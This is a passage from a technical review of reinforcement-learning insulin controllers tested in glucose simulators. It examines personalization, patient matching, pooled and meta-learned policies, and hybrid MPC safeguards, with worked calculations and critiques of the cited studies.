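With glucagon as well as insulin, the basal controller reached a TIR of 78.8% in adolescents.

None of these figures compares a policy before and after personalization, so the gains over conventional treatment could come mostly from the 30 or 180 days of personalization or mostly from the average-patient model. The only direct evidence is a learning curve for the version with glucagon. Zhu and colleagues report that the population model performed well from the start of personalization and that TIR tended to rise over the training period, but they don't state by how much. Testing the unpersonalized models over the same 90 days would have shown how much personalization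 added.

The two tasks also leave very different room for dangerous errors. A rough calculation with the rules that Fox and colleagues use, CR = 500/TDI and CF = 1800/TDI, gives an idea of the difference. If basal insulin is 40% of the daily total, doubling the basal rate for an hour adds TDI/60 units, which lowers glucose by

TDI/60 × 1800/TDI = 30 mg/dL

The average lunch in the bolus study has 110 grams of carbohydrate. Doubling the carbohydrate part of that bolus lowers glucose by an extra

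110 × TDI/500 × 1800/TDI = 396 mg/dL

TDI cancels in both lines, so by these rules the result is the same for a small child and a large adult. The real fall would be smaller, because linear estimates are too large at low glucose. The basal controller can still try its highest rate for an hour without much danger, but a bolus advisor with the same twofold limit could cause a severe overdose at a single meal. The limits on the bolus factors provide little protection unless the starting policy is already close to right for the patient. Zhu and colleagues add a rule that keeps the factors above 1 when glucose is high and below 1 when it is low, but this too depends on the standard formula suiting the patient.

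### Personalization in 2025 and 2026

In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (January 2025), Zhao, Chaw and colleagues still trained a separate policy from scratch for each simglucose patient. Each policy took more than 4,000 one-day episodes, equivalent to over a decade of real time. The policies had a median TIR of 87.5% across all thirty patients, but the paper notes that such policies often work only for the patient they were trained on and lists transfer as unsolved. The reward stays between 0 and 1 and has no large termination penalty. With it, adolescent#002 reached a TIR of 77.3%, so that patient does not need a warm start if the reward and algorithm are suitable.

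The closest recent test of adaptation starts from the patient's own treatment settings. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025) tests ABBA, an advisor for people who inject insulin and measure their glucose a few times a day. For two weeks, a standard advisor doses each virtual patient using individual settings that are off by up to 10%. ABBA uses these data to set its initial policy and, for unstable patients, to slow its learning. An actor-critic method then adjusts the basal dose every day and the bolus settings after every meal, keeping each between half and twice its initial value.

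Panagiotou and colleagues ran it on 101 virtual adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2.

| Measure | Weeks 1–2, standard advisor | Week 3, first week of learning | Week 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, TIR (%) | 71.7 | 69.7 | 86.7 |
| Type 1, time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Type 2, TIR (%) | 63.5 | 70.8 | 84.1 |
| Type 2, time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

The long-term gain is convincing, because type 1 patients who stayed on the standard advisor gained little more than one point of TIR over the three months. Early in learning, type 1 patients lost a little TIR but also had less hypoglycemia. In type 2 patients, hypoglycemia nearly doubled in the first week of learning and then almost disappeared. Failures in the Michigan study rose and fell in a similar way.

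Two design choices could explain the difference. The initial settings came from general equations for type 2 and from the simulator's individual values for type 1, so learning started further from a good treatment in type 2. Panagiotou and colleagues also penalized hyperglycemia ten times as heavily as hypoglycemia in type 2, did the reverse in type 1, and let the type 2 settings change twice as fast. A poor starting point and an aggressive learning rule would both cause early overdoses, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

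Learning had a drawback in type 1 diabetes as well. Virtual patients received a glucose tablet whenever their glucose fell below 30 mg/dL. Under the standard advisor, 12 patients needed tablets, about 160 times in total. Under ABBA, 19 patients needed them, but only about 34 times in total. Learning thus made severe lows much rarer overall but apparently caused some in patients who would otherwise have had none. The study does not report when the severe lows occurred, though it identifies hypoglycemia as the main challenge of the initial phase.

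These results only partly support the Michigan pattern. Months of learning on the patient greatly improved control, but the early risk appeared clearly in only one of the two groups. ABBA did not start from another patient's policy, and all its patients were adults, so the study gives no evidence about moving a policy between children.

*Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026) starts from a controller tuned for a whole population. The controller is not a reinforcement-learning policy; it uses model-predictive control, which plans doses with a model of glucose. Once a day, the method adjusts the level of insulin the controller works around and how strongly it limits doses when earlier insulin is still active. On 100 virtual adults, TIR improved by 2% after four weeks, 3% after eight and 4% after 17. The gain is smaller than ABBA's, but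 the method changes only these two settings of a controller that already works.

### Trial and error on the new patient

Starting from an existing policy mainly avoids repeating the part of training that is the same for every patient. The policy already gives insulin after glucose rises and holds back when it falls, so training on the new patient skips the long period in which a random network learns this. In the Michigan study, this shortened training by 5,000 of 6,000 days.

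The remaining 1,000 days are still far too many for clinical use, and even 200 days, by which point most runs beat PID, would be hard to justify. The offline method of Emerson and colleagues learns from the records of a working controller, so it is a safer way to collect a real patient's first data than the fine-tuning Fox and colleagues used.

Some experimentation is hard to avoid, because a patient's response to a different dose is uncertain until someone tries it. Kashani and colleagues make small deliberate changes to their two settings and estimate from the daily results which direction lowers the risk. They prove a bound on the error of that estimate. Apart from a term that depends on the true slope, it is

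(√10/2) · ν/c + (√10/4) · L · c

In this bound, c is the size of the deliberate changes to the settings, ν is the largest random day-to-day variation in risk, and L measures how quickly the slope changes as the settings change. If c is very small, daily variation hides the effect of a change. If c is very large, the result is a poor estimate of the slope at the current settings. The sum is smallest at c = √(2ν/L), so four times as much daily variation requires changes twice as large. By this bound, patients with irregular meals and unstable glucose need the largest changes, but a wrong dose may also be most dangerous for them.

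## Choosing a similar patient to learn from

Fox and colleagues borrowed each starting policy from an arbitrary patient in the right age group, and Zhu and colleagues started from an average one. In their 2026 study of simglucose, Basu and colleagues chose a virtual patient who responds to insulin much as the new patient does. They transferred a neural network that predicts glucose, rather than a policy, and trained the new patient's policy on its predictions. A network from a matched patient sped up learning in the examples they show, but those examples cover only two adults, and the index used for matching is a rough measure of insulin response.

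### From 100 to 120 mg/dL

To compute the index, Basu and colleagues set a virtual patient's glucose to 100 mg/dL, with no food or active insulin in the body. They give the smallest dose on the list for that age group, about 0.23 units for adults, 0.18 for adolescents and 0.09 for children. They then give no more insulin and measure how long glucose takes to climb to 120. The index of patient p is

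κ_p = (120 − 100) / (i_min × T_p)

where i_min is the dose and T_p is the time. A low index means that glucose climbed slowly, which Basu and colleagues read as high insulin sensitivity.

Take two invented adults, A and B. After 0.23 units, A reaches 120 mg/dL in 100 minutes and B in 200:

κ_A = 20 / (0.23 × 100) ≈ 0.87

κ_B = 20 / (0.23 × 200) ≈ 0.43

Both values are in mg/dL per minute per unit. By the index, B is twice as sensitive as A.

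That could easily be wrong, because the dose is so small. If basal insulin is 40% of the daily total, the average adult's pump delivers 0.23 units in about 15 minutes. The time glucose takes to climb therefore depends heavily on how fast it rises without insulin. Suppose A would have taken 90 minutes without the dose and B 190, so that the dose delayed each patient by ten minutes. In that time A's glucose would have risen by about 2 mg/dL and B's by about 1, so insulin lowered A's glucose twice as much, yet the index ranks B as more sensitive. A second run without the dose would isolate the effect of insulin, and it takes little effort in a simulator.

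The index may still help to choose a glucose predictor, since a predictor also has to get the rise without insulin right.

### Groups that do not follow insulin need

All ten children except child#008 had similar indices. The adolescents formed two groups of roughly equal size. The adults formed three groups according to the study's figure caption, but two according to its text: adults #003, #004, #006 and #007 in one, and the remaining six in the other. The experiments are compatible with both counts, because they place #002 and #008 in one group and #003 in another.

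Basu and colleagues give no rule for separating the groups, so the number of groups may be a matter of judgement. The same difficulty arises with real people. Kistkins, Luganceva and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct insulin sensitivity profiles revealed by clustering based on continuous glucose monitoring*, grouped 75 people with type 1 diabetes by their sensor readings. The best number of groups was eleven by one standard criterion and six by another.

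The groups in simglucose do not match patients' insulin needs. Child#005 and child#007 need about twice as much insulin as the other children, but the outlier is child#008, which Fox and colleagues listed among the patients that were consistently hard to control. Adults #003 and #004 share a group although they need 56 and 34 units a day. The adult groups agree with Logé and colleagues' comparison of learned dosing rules, in which adult #3 differed from #1 and #2. So the index seems to reflect differences between patients that total daily insulin does not.

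### Practising on predicted glucose

The training goes as follows:

1. Basu and colleagues train an expert policy on the reference patient and record 10,000 episodes of its dosing.
2. They train the predictor on these records. It is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it takes up to 15 steps of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data, at nine minutes per step, and predicts the next glucose value.
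3. They copy the predictor to the new patient, whose policy starts untrained.
4. After each real dose, the copied predictor runs five steps (45 minutes) ahead, using its own predictions as input. The policy chooses the imagined doses, with a lot of randomness so that it tries unusual ones. In the published algorithm, no new meals arrive during these 45 minutes.
5. The policy trains on the real and imagined steps together.
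6. Every so often, the predictor trains on the new patient's real data.

This is a version of an older algorithm called Dyna-Q. The policy is a Q-network, as in Zhu and colleagues' basal controller, and the 45 minutes provide a target for its estimate Q of each dose's value:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + … + γ⁴·r_(t+4) + γ⁵·max Q(s_(t+5), a)

The first five terms are intermediate rewards, mostly computed from predicted glucose. The last term is the network's estimate of all later rewards. It has to account for most of a dose's effect, because pump insulin typically acts for two to five hours (Potosnak, Challu and colleagues, 2023, *Global Deep Forecasting with Patient-Specific Pharmacokinetics*).

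The method reduces the data needed only from the new patient. If the expert's episodes lasted about seven hours, like those of the finished policies, its 10,000 episodes would amount to nearly eight years of records from the reference patient.

A poorly matched predictor can teach the policy the wrong doses. If the reference patient is half as sensitive to insulin as the new one, the predicted fall in glucose after a dose is about half the real fall, and the policy learns to give too much insulin until real data correct it. Errors also build up over the five steps. Basu and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm, because predictions that remain physiologically plausible add variety to the training data. But a plausible prediction can still be wrong about the effect of a dose.

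### Matched and unmatched reference patients

In the main comparison, adult#006's policy learned significantly better with the predictor of adult#003, a patient in the same group, than when it started from scratch. Adult#008, from another group, got little benefit from adult#003's predictor. Performance improved when Basu and colleagues instead used the predictor of adult#002, who is in adult#008's group. They conclude that a predictor is worth transferring if it comes from a matched patient, and that otherwise it is better to learn from the new patient alone.

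These results are averages over three random seeds, and only adult#008 had two different reference patients. Adult#002's predictor may simply be better for everyone. Giving it to adult#006 would test this, because it should help adult#006 less than adult#003's predictor did if matching matters. Basu and colleagues picked each reference patient at random from a group, so the experiment tests whether group membership matters, not whether the closest patient, which their method would choose in practice, is the best choice.

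Evidence connecting the index to the learning curves is also missing. Basu and colleagues report very small prediction errors, but these are for the patients each predictor trained on. Testing adult#003's predictor on adult#006 or adult#008 before any fine-tuning would show directly whether patients with similar indices have similar dynamics.

Basu and colleagues state in their abstract that matching speeds up convergence in all three age groups, but they do not quantify the time saved. They publish learning curves only for adults and describe the trends in children and adolescents as similar. In children, any unmatched pair must include child#008, because the other nine are all in one group.

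One baseline, a predictor that never trained on the new patient's data, did consistently worse than one that did. Another baseline used the reference patient's expert policy without further training. It worked well at first, but policies that trained on the new patient overtook it. Basu and colleagues did not try fine-tuning that expert policy, so it is unknown whether transferring a predictor works better than the warm starts in the Michigan study.

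They also compared the method with conventional treatment on one patient per age group, each with a matched reference patient. Episodes end when glucose reaches 70 or 200 mg/dL. Basu and colleagues used the same limits in their 2023 study, where they lowered simglucose's upper limit from 350 to 200 to keep the search small. The table shows the mean episode lengths, converted to hours, and the share of that time spent between 100 and 150 mg/dL, the target zone in the reward.

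| Patient | Fixed basal rate and meal boluses | PID | Policy with matched predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult#006 | 3.5 h, 50% | 3.5 h, 50% | 6.8 h, 52% |
| Adolescent#010 | 3.1 h, 43% | 3.0 h, 44% | 5.8 h, 46% |
| Child#010 | 2.9 h, 47% | 2.5 h, 45% | 6.8 h, 51% |

The learned policies keep glucose within the limits about twice as long, but the share of time in the target zone during an episode is only slightly higher. Even the best average episode length is under seven hours, so glucose would typically leave the limits within a day. Episode lengths also varied a great deal. For adult#006, the confidence interval over 100 episodes implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 hours, so some episodes must have been much shorter than the average.

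The comparison is not entirely even. The fixed treatment used the reference patient's settings instead of the treated patient's. PID used settings tuned to the treated patient but, unlike the learned policy, received no information about carbohydrates.

### Five minutes ahead in Ohio

Basu and colleagues also tested a predictor on a real person, patient 540 in the Ohio T1DM dataset. The dataset contains about eight weeks of sensor and pump records for each of twelve people. The predictor was trained only on simulated data from adult#004. It predicted the correct glucose zone 91.31% of the time, which Basu and colleagues describe as strong zero-shot generalization.

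The task was easy. The predictor forecast a single five-minute step, and the zones were below 80, 80 to 130 and above 130 mg/dL. Basu and colleagues had removed all readings outside 70 to 200 mg/dL, so the "hypoglycemia" zone contained only readings between 70 and 80, which are not hypoglycemic by the usual definition.

Predicting that glucose will stay the same works well over five minutes. If readings are spread evenly between 70 and 200 mg/dL and change by 4 mg/dL on average from one to the next, the chance of crossing one of the two boundaries is about 2 × 4/130, or 6%, so the no-change forecast is right about 94% of the time. The true figure for patient 540 could be higher or lower. *MetaboNet* (2026) cites a recent consensus that researchers should compare glucose predictors with simple baselines of this kind, but Basu and colleagues report none for the Ohio data, which makes the 91.31%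 hard to interpret.

The score is also weak evidence about dosing. Basu and colleagues left patient 540's boluses out of the input, so the predictor cannot have scored well by learning the effects of large doses. Yet a policy's choice of dose must depend on how glucose would differ between one dose and another.

A model can predict glucose well without representing how insulin affects it. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested forecasting models on four groups of real patients. One model was built so that its glucose forecast cannot depend on insulin. In two of the groups, it caught more episodes of hypoglycemia at least 15 minutes in advance than any other model. It would be useless for guiding dosing because it predicts the same glucose for every dose.

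Namazi and Shakeri then used virtual adults to compare predicted and simulated glucose after changes to the insulin plan. When the basal rate changed, several forecasters got the direction of the effect wrong in more than 90% of cases. The forecasters were trained on records from a controller that gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, and a model can learn from such records to associate insulin with high glucose. Some models predicted the effect of boluses better, but even these often led to doses with a higher simulated risk. In *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020), an LSTM trained on real data made similar forecasts with and without a bolus.

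The problem is general in reinforcement learning with learned models. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that better one-step predictions do not always lead to better control. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), reports that prediction accuracy and control performance are often uncorrelated.

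The predictors that Basu and colleagues used for policy training could have the same weakness, because they also learned from records of a policy that was trying to control glucose. The Ohio predictor was a separate network that learned from random doses, which avoids the misleading link between insulin and high glucose. The better policies on adults #006 and #008 are some evidence, and better evidence than the Ohio score, that the policy-training predictors captured useful effects of insulin, at least in simulation.

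### The untested case against an average

Basu and colleagues did not train one predictor on the whole cohort. They argue that such a predictor would fit the population mean, which outliers can distort, and would bias the policy towards patients with average dynamics. None of their baselines is a predictor trained on pooled data, so the paper does not test this argument.

The argument is right if the predictor cannot tell patients apart. With squared error as the training objective, the best forecast from a history s is

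Σ P(p | s) · f_p(s)

where f_p(s) is the forecast for patient p, and P(p | s) is the probability that the history came from that patient. Suppose a dose lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL in one patient and by 4 in another. If the history gives no clue, the pooled forecast is a fall of 12, which is wrong for both. If it points to the first patient with 90% probability, the forecast is 18.4. A pooled predictor can therefore come close to an individual one when the recent data identify the patient's dynamics.

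The limited evidence on forecasting favours pooling. Potosnak and colleagues compared pooled and individual models on the same Ohio dataset, and the pooled model had the lower error for all twelve people. For patient 540, the mean error over the next 30 minutes was 10.1 mg/dL with the pooled model and 12.1 with the individual one. Basu and colleagues cite this study but do not discuss the result. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (2026) also concludes that population models are preferable because personal data, though they improve performance, are limited.

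These findings leave the question open for dosing. The pooled model received each person's age, weight and identity and had trained on all twelve people, so it was neither an anonymous average nor a model for new patients. Lower forecast error also may not lead to better doses. To test the argument directly, Basu and colleagues could train a pooled predictor on the same amount of simulated data, copy it to adults #006 and #008 and compare the learning curves.

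Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) compare policies for a whole population, a cluster of patients and one individual in the *MedGym* benchmark's simulations of sepsis and acute low blood pressure. They report that the degree of personalization materially affects performance.

### Measuring a real patient

The index is easy to compute in simglucose because the experimenter can set the patient's state. A real person cannot start the test at 100 mg/dL with no active insulin. Clearing the insulin would take hours without the pump, and glucose would probably rise well past 100 in that time. Going without insulin for long is also dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes.

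It is safer to estimate insulin sensitivity from ordinary records. Fabris, Ozaslan and Breton (2019) do this with sensor, pump and meal data in *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing*. They use a Kalman filter, which predicts each reading with a model and then corrects the estimate according to the error. The filter updates the estimate every five minutes, and several weeks of data give a typical daily profile of insulin sensitivity. Fabris and colleagues tested the method only on virtual adults.

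Their profile is a different quantity from κ, so the reference patients would need new estimates by the same method. The profile also changes with the time of day, and exercise can shift sensitivity for hours afterwards. A real patient might resemble one reference patient in the morning and another at night, which cannot happen in simglucose.

Sensor readings alone are less suitable. The six groups that Kistkins and colleagues chose differed in estimated insulin sensitivity, but the estimate was partly calculated from HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over recent months. Groups formed by glucose level would therefore differ somewhat in estimated sensitivity even if everyone responded to insulin identically. Glucose levels also depend on how well the current treatment works.

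An index may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues put patients in the same cluster when each one's model predicts the other's data well. A clinic could similarly run every reference patient's predictor on a few weeks of the new patient's records and choose the reference patient whose predictor has the smallest error. Because a predictor can forecast well and still get the effect of insulin wrong, the comparison should focus on the hours after unusually large or small doses.

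### A different dose list for each age group

The policy chooses from eleven doses, up to 2.5 units for adults, 2 for adolescents and 1 for children. Basu and colleagues transfer only within an age group. Their design would make transfer between groups awkward because the predictor receives each dose's place on the list, not the number of units. An adult's predictor would therefore treat a child's third step above zero, about 0.27 units, as 0.69 units.

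This misreading could help. The largest dose is between 4.4% and 4.9% of the mean daily insulin in each age group, so the same position on the list is a similar dose relative to the average patient's needs. Keeping the position and changing the units would therefore roughly rescale the dose by age. The index κ, however, cannot be compared across age groups in the same way. If an adult and a child take equally long to reach 120 mg/dL, the child's κ is about 2.6 times higher, only because the formula divides by a smaller dose.

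The dose lists do not correct for differences in scale within an age group. Based on their correction factors, any dose on the children's list lowers glucose more than twice as far in child#003 as in child#005. The index puts both in the same group, so either could serve as the other's reference patient. Fox and colleagues' patient-specific dose scale would reduce this mismatch before learning began.

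## Training on many patients at once: pooled policies and meta-learning

Basu and colleagues argued against training on a whole cohort but did not test the idea. Other groups have trained pooled policies on many patients at once. Pooling should reduce the loss that Kwon and colleagues measured after training on one patient, because a pooled policy receives more reward if it can distinguish between patients. Meta-learning trains a policy on many patients so that it can adapt to a new one with little data. Few studies of either method clearly report scores for patients not used in training.

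### One dose for two patients

A pooled policy maximizes the average score of its n training patients:

(1/n) Σ J(π, θ_k)

What the policy learns depends on whether its input shows what kind of patient it is dosing.

If child#003 and adult#005 are both at 250 mg/dL with no meal on the way, the linear dosing rule gives about 1 unit for the child and 4.2 for the adult to reach 139 mg/dL, where the Magni risk is zero. A policy that cannot distinguish the two has to give both the same dose. The dose with the lowest average risk is about 1.1 units, which leaves the adult at 221 mg/dL. Because overdoses raise the risk so steeply, a pooled policy with no information about the patient treats everyone almost as if they were as sensitive as the child.

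A policy can do better when it is given a record of earlier doses and their effects. A dose scale like the one Fox and colleagues used removes much of the difference between patients before training starts.

### Eighteen patients for training, six for testing

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) divided simglucose's 30 patients into 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. Each group has equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children, so the test group has two of each.

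They wanted to know how the timing of decisions in medical records affects policies trained on those records. Doctors adjust treatment at irregular times, but researchers usually average the records into fixed windows before training. Frost and colleagues modified simglucose so that each dosing decision stays in force for a random period of between ten minutes and two hours. The experiment then ran as follows:

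1. They trained a policy by trial and error on the 18 training patients.
2. Using the validation patients, they picked a version with 70 to 80% of the best performance, as a stand-in for a competent but imperfect clinician.
3. They recorded ten million steps of its dosing.
4. They trained three offline algorithms on these records, either unaltered or resampled in several ways, and used the validation patients to decide when to stop.
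5. They repeated the training 50 times per combination and tested each result on 30 two-day episodes for each of the six test patients.

With unaltered records, two of the three algorithms clearly outperformed the clinician policy on the test patients; the third only imitates the recorded doses. The improvement from offline training therefore carried over to patients that neither policy had trained on. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician policy, and up to 60% worse than with unaltered records. The test patients were the same in both cases, so poor results on new patients can come from how researchers prepared the data as well as from the patients.

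Frost and colleagues also tested whether recorded data can predict how well a policy will do before anyone uses it. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to estimate a policy's total reward from such data. They trained the network on the 18 training patients' records, then estimated rewards from the starting states of the six test patients. The estimates were fairly accurate with unaltered records, but with averaged records they were 1.5 to 3 times the clinician policy's performance for policies that actually matched it or did worse.

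The study does not measure a generalization gap, because it gives no scores for the finished policies on the 18 training patients. Its confidence intervals come from repeated training with one fixed split, so they cover the randomness of training but not the choice of test patients. With two test patients per age group, an unusual adolescent such as adolescent#002 has only a one in five chance of being in the test group.

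All patients share one dose range, from 0 to 0.5 units per minute. At the maximum rate, child#003 would receive a whole day's insulin in 32 minutes. If basal insulin is 40% of the daily total, this child's basal rate is 0.9% of the maximum, and adult#005's is 3.8%. The policy has to infer these differences from the recent history of glucose, insulin and meals, and the results suggest that it can do so at least in part. A patient-specific scale might have made this easier.

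### A network that copied a better-informed teacher

In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained their policies on a single virtual patient but tested them on a distribution of new ones. They used the fourteen-state Hovorka model of glucose and insulin, so their time-in-range (TIR) figures are not comparable with those from simglucose.

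In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy a teacher's decisions. Here the teacher is a model-predictive controller (MPC) with access to the virtual patient's parameters and full internal state. The policy, a recurrent network, receives only sensor readings, meals and past insulin doses. The meals include those of the next two and a half hours, which makes the task much easier than with unannounced meals.

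A network trained only on examples of good control has no examples of recovering from its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore gradually shifted the doses given to the patient in training towards those the network would give, while still recording the teacher's best dose as the correct answer in each situation. After 20 rounds, this gave a TIR of 79.6% on the training patient, compared with 17.4% for ordinary copying.

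They then tested the finished policies in 90 one-day simulations on the training patient and 90 on a cohort. For the cohort, each simulation used new parameters drawn from a distribution that other researchers had derived from clinical data. The policies had not trained on this distribution. The table gives the mean TIR with the same meal pattern as in training.

| Controller | Training patient (%) | New patients (%) |
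|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with each patient's true state and parameters | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| MPC with an estimated state and the training patient's parameters | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| Network, mean of its sampled doses | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Network, sampled dose chosen by glucose level | 91.7 | 85.6 |

The last row shows the best version of the policy. Making meals later and larger than in training had almost no effect on its TIR, which was 91.4% on the training patient. On new patients with the same meal changes, TIR was 85.9%. Nearly all of this drop was due to hyperglycemia, and new patients spent less than 0.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL.

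The benchmark by Kwon and colleagues left open whether the unseen patients were simply harder to control. The teacher, which had full knowledge of each patient, lost less than one point on them, so most of the network's six-point drop is probably a real transfer loss. The evidence is not conclusive, because scores so close to 100% could hide differences that matter to a controller with less information.

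The last two rows show results for the same network with two ways of choosing a dose. Chen and colleagues run the network 47 times per decision with random parts switched off, which gives 47 slightly different doses. One version takes the mean, and the other takes a low dose from the sample when glucose is near 70 mg/dL and a high one when it is near 180. At 92 mg/dL, for example, it takes the tenth lowest. The second version gained more than five points on the training patient but almost nothing on new ones. The sampled doses spread more widely on the new patients, as expected if the spread reflects uncertainty, but detecting that a patient is unfamiliar doesn't necessarily lead to a better dose.

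### Shared models and federated training

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared controller can have acceptable average results while working badly for some patients. The controller plans doses with the same learned glucose model and dose limits for every patient. On ten simglucose adults and adolescents, it reached a mean TIR of 77.6%, with 3.8% of the time in hypoglycemia, just within the clinical limit of 4%. The worst two patients averaged 11.0% of the time in hypoglycemia. In a larger test with thirty patients, adolescents did worst, and the worst fifth of them spent 16.9% of the time in hypoglycemia.

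Zhang and colleagues describe no split by patient, so the model may have trained on these patients. They count twelve adults and eight children among the thirty, although simglucose has ten of each. They conclude that one set of control parameters cannot serve everyone, but their evidence mostly concerns the dose limits. In the run they analyzed, a safety layer changed every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.665 units every five minutes. These changes add up to about 480 units a day, seven times what even adult#005 needs. The shared limits therefore probably determined most of the doses.

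Federated learning pools what different devices have learned without pooling their data. Each patient's device trains a copy of the policy and sends the network's weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back:

w = Σ (n_k / N) · w_k

Here w_k are the weights from device k, n_k is the amount of data it used, and N is the total. *Privacy-Preserving Glycemic Management in Type 1 Diabetes* (Sarani Rad and Li, 2025) extends this standard formula to account for risk and differences between patients. Its system, PRIMO-FRL, trains soft actor-critic policies on the thirty simglucose patients for 300 rounds of five days. Federated training keeps raw data on the patient's device, but the averaged policy still has to suit patients with very different needs.

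Sarani Rad and Li write that they checked the model on held-out patients, but they also write that they trained it on all thirty patients. The scores cover all thirty too, ten in each age group. The reported TIR of 76.5% therefore appears to come from training patients and doesn't show how well the model works on new ones.

The TIR figures for adults, children and adolescents are 81.48%, 77.78% and 70.37%, which match 22/27, 21/27 and 19/27. Ten patients over five days would produce 14,400 readings per group, and with that many readings, all three figures would be very unlikely to match multiples of 1/27 by chance. Each score may have been calculated from as few as 27 values.

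### A good policy or a good starting point

Researchers can also personalize a pooled policy. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) fine-tunes a population policy separately for 25 patients outside its training set, using about three months of recorded data from each. Estimated control improved on average, and the lowest estimated TIR among these patients rose from 38% to 50%. The personalized policies gave less basal insulin when glucose was heading below 200 mg/dL and more when it was heading above. These gains were estimated with fitted Q-evaluation rather than measured by treating patients with the new policies. Frost and colleagues found that the accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation depends on how researchers prepare the data.

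Meta-learning makes the starting point itself the object of training. It typically learns from a distribution of tasks, as *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) explains, and in diabetes each patient is a task. A popular algorithm, MAML, looks for a policy that does well after a few updates on a new task. It maximizes

(1/n) Σ J(π_k′, θ_k)

where π_k′ is the policy after those updates on patient k. The pooled objective has the same form but scores the policy before any updates.

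The difference matters for safety. Suppose a child needs 1 unit and an adult needs 4. The penalty grows with the square of the dosing error, and the same error is penalized four times as much for the child. The best common dose is 1.6 units. If the controller can take one learning step for each patient, that step might correct 80% of the child's error but only 20% of the adult's, because the adult's penalty changes more slowly with the dose. The starting dose that gives the best results after this step is 3.4 units. The step lowers the child's dose to about 1.5 and raises the adult's to about 3.5, a much better overall result than starting from 1.6. But before the step, the child receives more than three times the right dose.

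This example is invented, but it shows one way meta-learning could cause the unsafe adaptation that Kwon and colleagues warn about, since the policy that learns fastest from a new patient's data may be unsafe while it collects that data.

### Meta-HyCPAP: falling back on a conventional controller

In *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lv, Wu and colleagues present Meta-HyCPAP, their hybrid of reinforcement learning and MPC. Its first stage is ordinary pooled training on a set of patients. Doses can range from zero to ten times the patient's own basal rate. The policy's inputs include the announced carbohydrate, the meal bolus and the insulin still active.

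Adaptation to a new patient takes three steps:

1. The pooled policy doses the new patient and collects a small amount of data, about six days' worth.
2. The policy trains on those data.
3. It trains again on data from the old patients, with more weight on the data that look most like the new patient's.

For the third step, a simple classifier learns to distinguish new data from old. An old data point that the classifier could easily mistake for a new one gets a high weight β. (The paper words this ratio the other way round, which would favour the least relevant data, so this is probably a slip.) The method then measures how much of the old data is useful:

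ESS = (Σβ)² / (m · Σβ²)

where m is the number of data points. If all the weights are equal, ESS is 1. With weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is 16/(4 × 10) = 0.4. During this step, a penalty of (1 − ESS)/2 times the squared change in the network's weights holds the policy near its pooled version. The penalty is strongest for a patient unlike any in the training set. That limits the harm from irrelevant data, but it also keeps the policy close to a pooled one that may suit this patient badly.

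The final dose combines the learned policy with an MPC. The learned part is an ensemble, several policies that share part of one network. Each member m outputs a normal distribution over doses with mean μ_m and variance σ_m². The ensemble's mean μ_E is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

σ_E² = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ_E²

where M is the number of members. This variance grows when the members disagree. With μ_C and σ_C² for the MPC's dose and variance, the combined dose is

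μ = (μ_E · σ_C² + μ_C · σ_E²) / (σ_E² + σ_C²)

A large σ_E² therefore gives the MPC more influence. For example, suppose the MPC's dose is 1.0 unit per hour with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the ensemble has two members, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the members' doses are 1.9 and 2.1, σ_E² is 0.02 and the combined dose is 1.67, closer to the ensemble's mean of 2.0. If their doses are 1.0 and 3.0, the mean is still 2.0, but σ_E² is 1.01 and the combined dose falls to 1.04.

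The safeguard works only if the members give different outputs when they are wrong. They share part of a network and all their training data, so they could all make the same error on an unusual patient. Lv and colleagues set the MPC's variance to a fixed value chosen by experiment, so it does not grow when the MPC's model fits the patient badly. Huang and colleagues criticize that model as linear and unable to capture all glucose dynamics, and their hybrid instead learns a model from the patient's data.

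### Six days of data from ten adults

Lv and colleagues tested the system on ten adults in the UVA/Padova simulator and included no children or adolescents. They used three two-day meal plans, with and without meal announcements, and ran each combination 20 times per patient. The table gives the averages over all six combinations.

| Controller | Training on the treated patient | TIR (%) | Time below 70 mg/dL (%) |
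|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | none | 79.6 | 0.2 |
| Adapted policy without MPC | about six days | 79.9 | 2.0 |
| Meta-HyCPAP | about six days | 81.5 | 0.2 |
| Individual policy without MPC | full training | 83.5 | 0.4 |
| Individual policy with MPC | full training | 84.4 | 0.2 |

Meta-HyCPAP gains about two points over the MPC, or two fifths of the gain from full individual training. This is a good result for six days of data, though the absolute improvement is modest.

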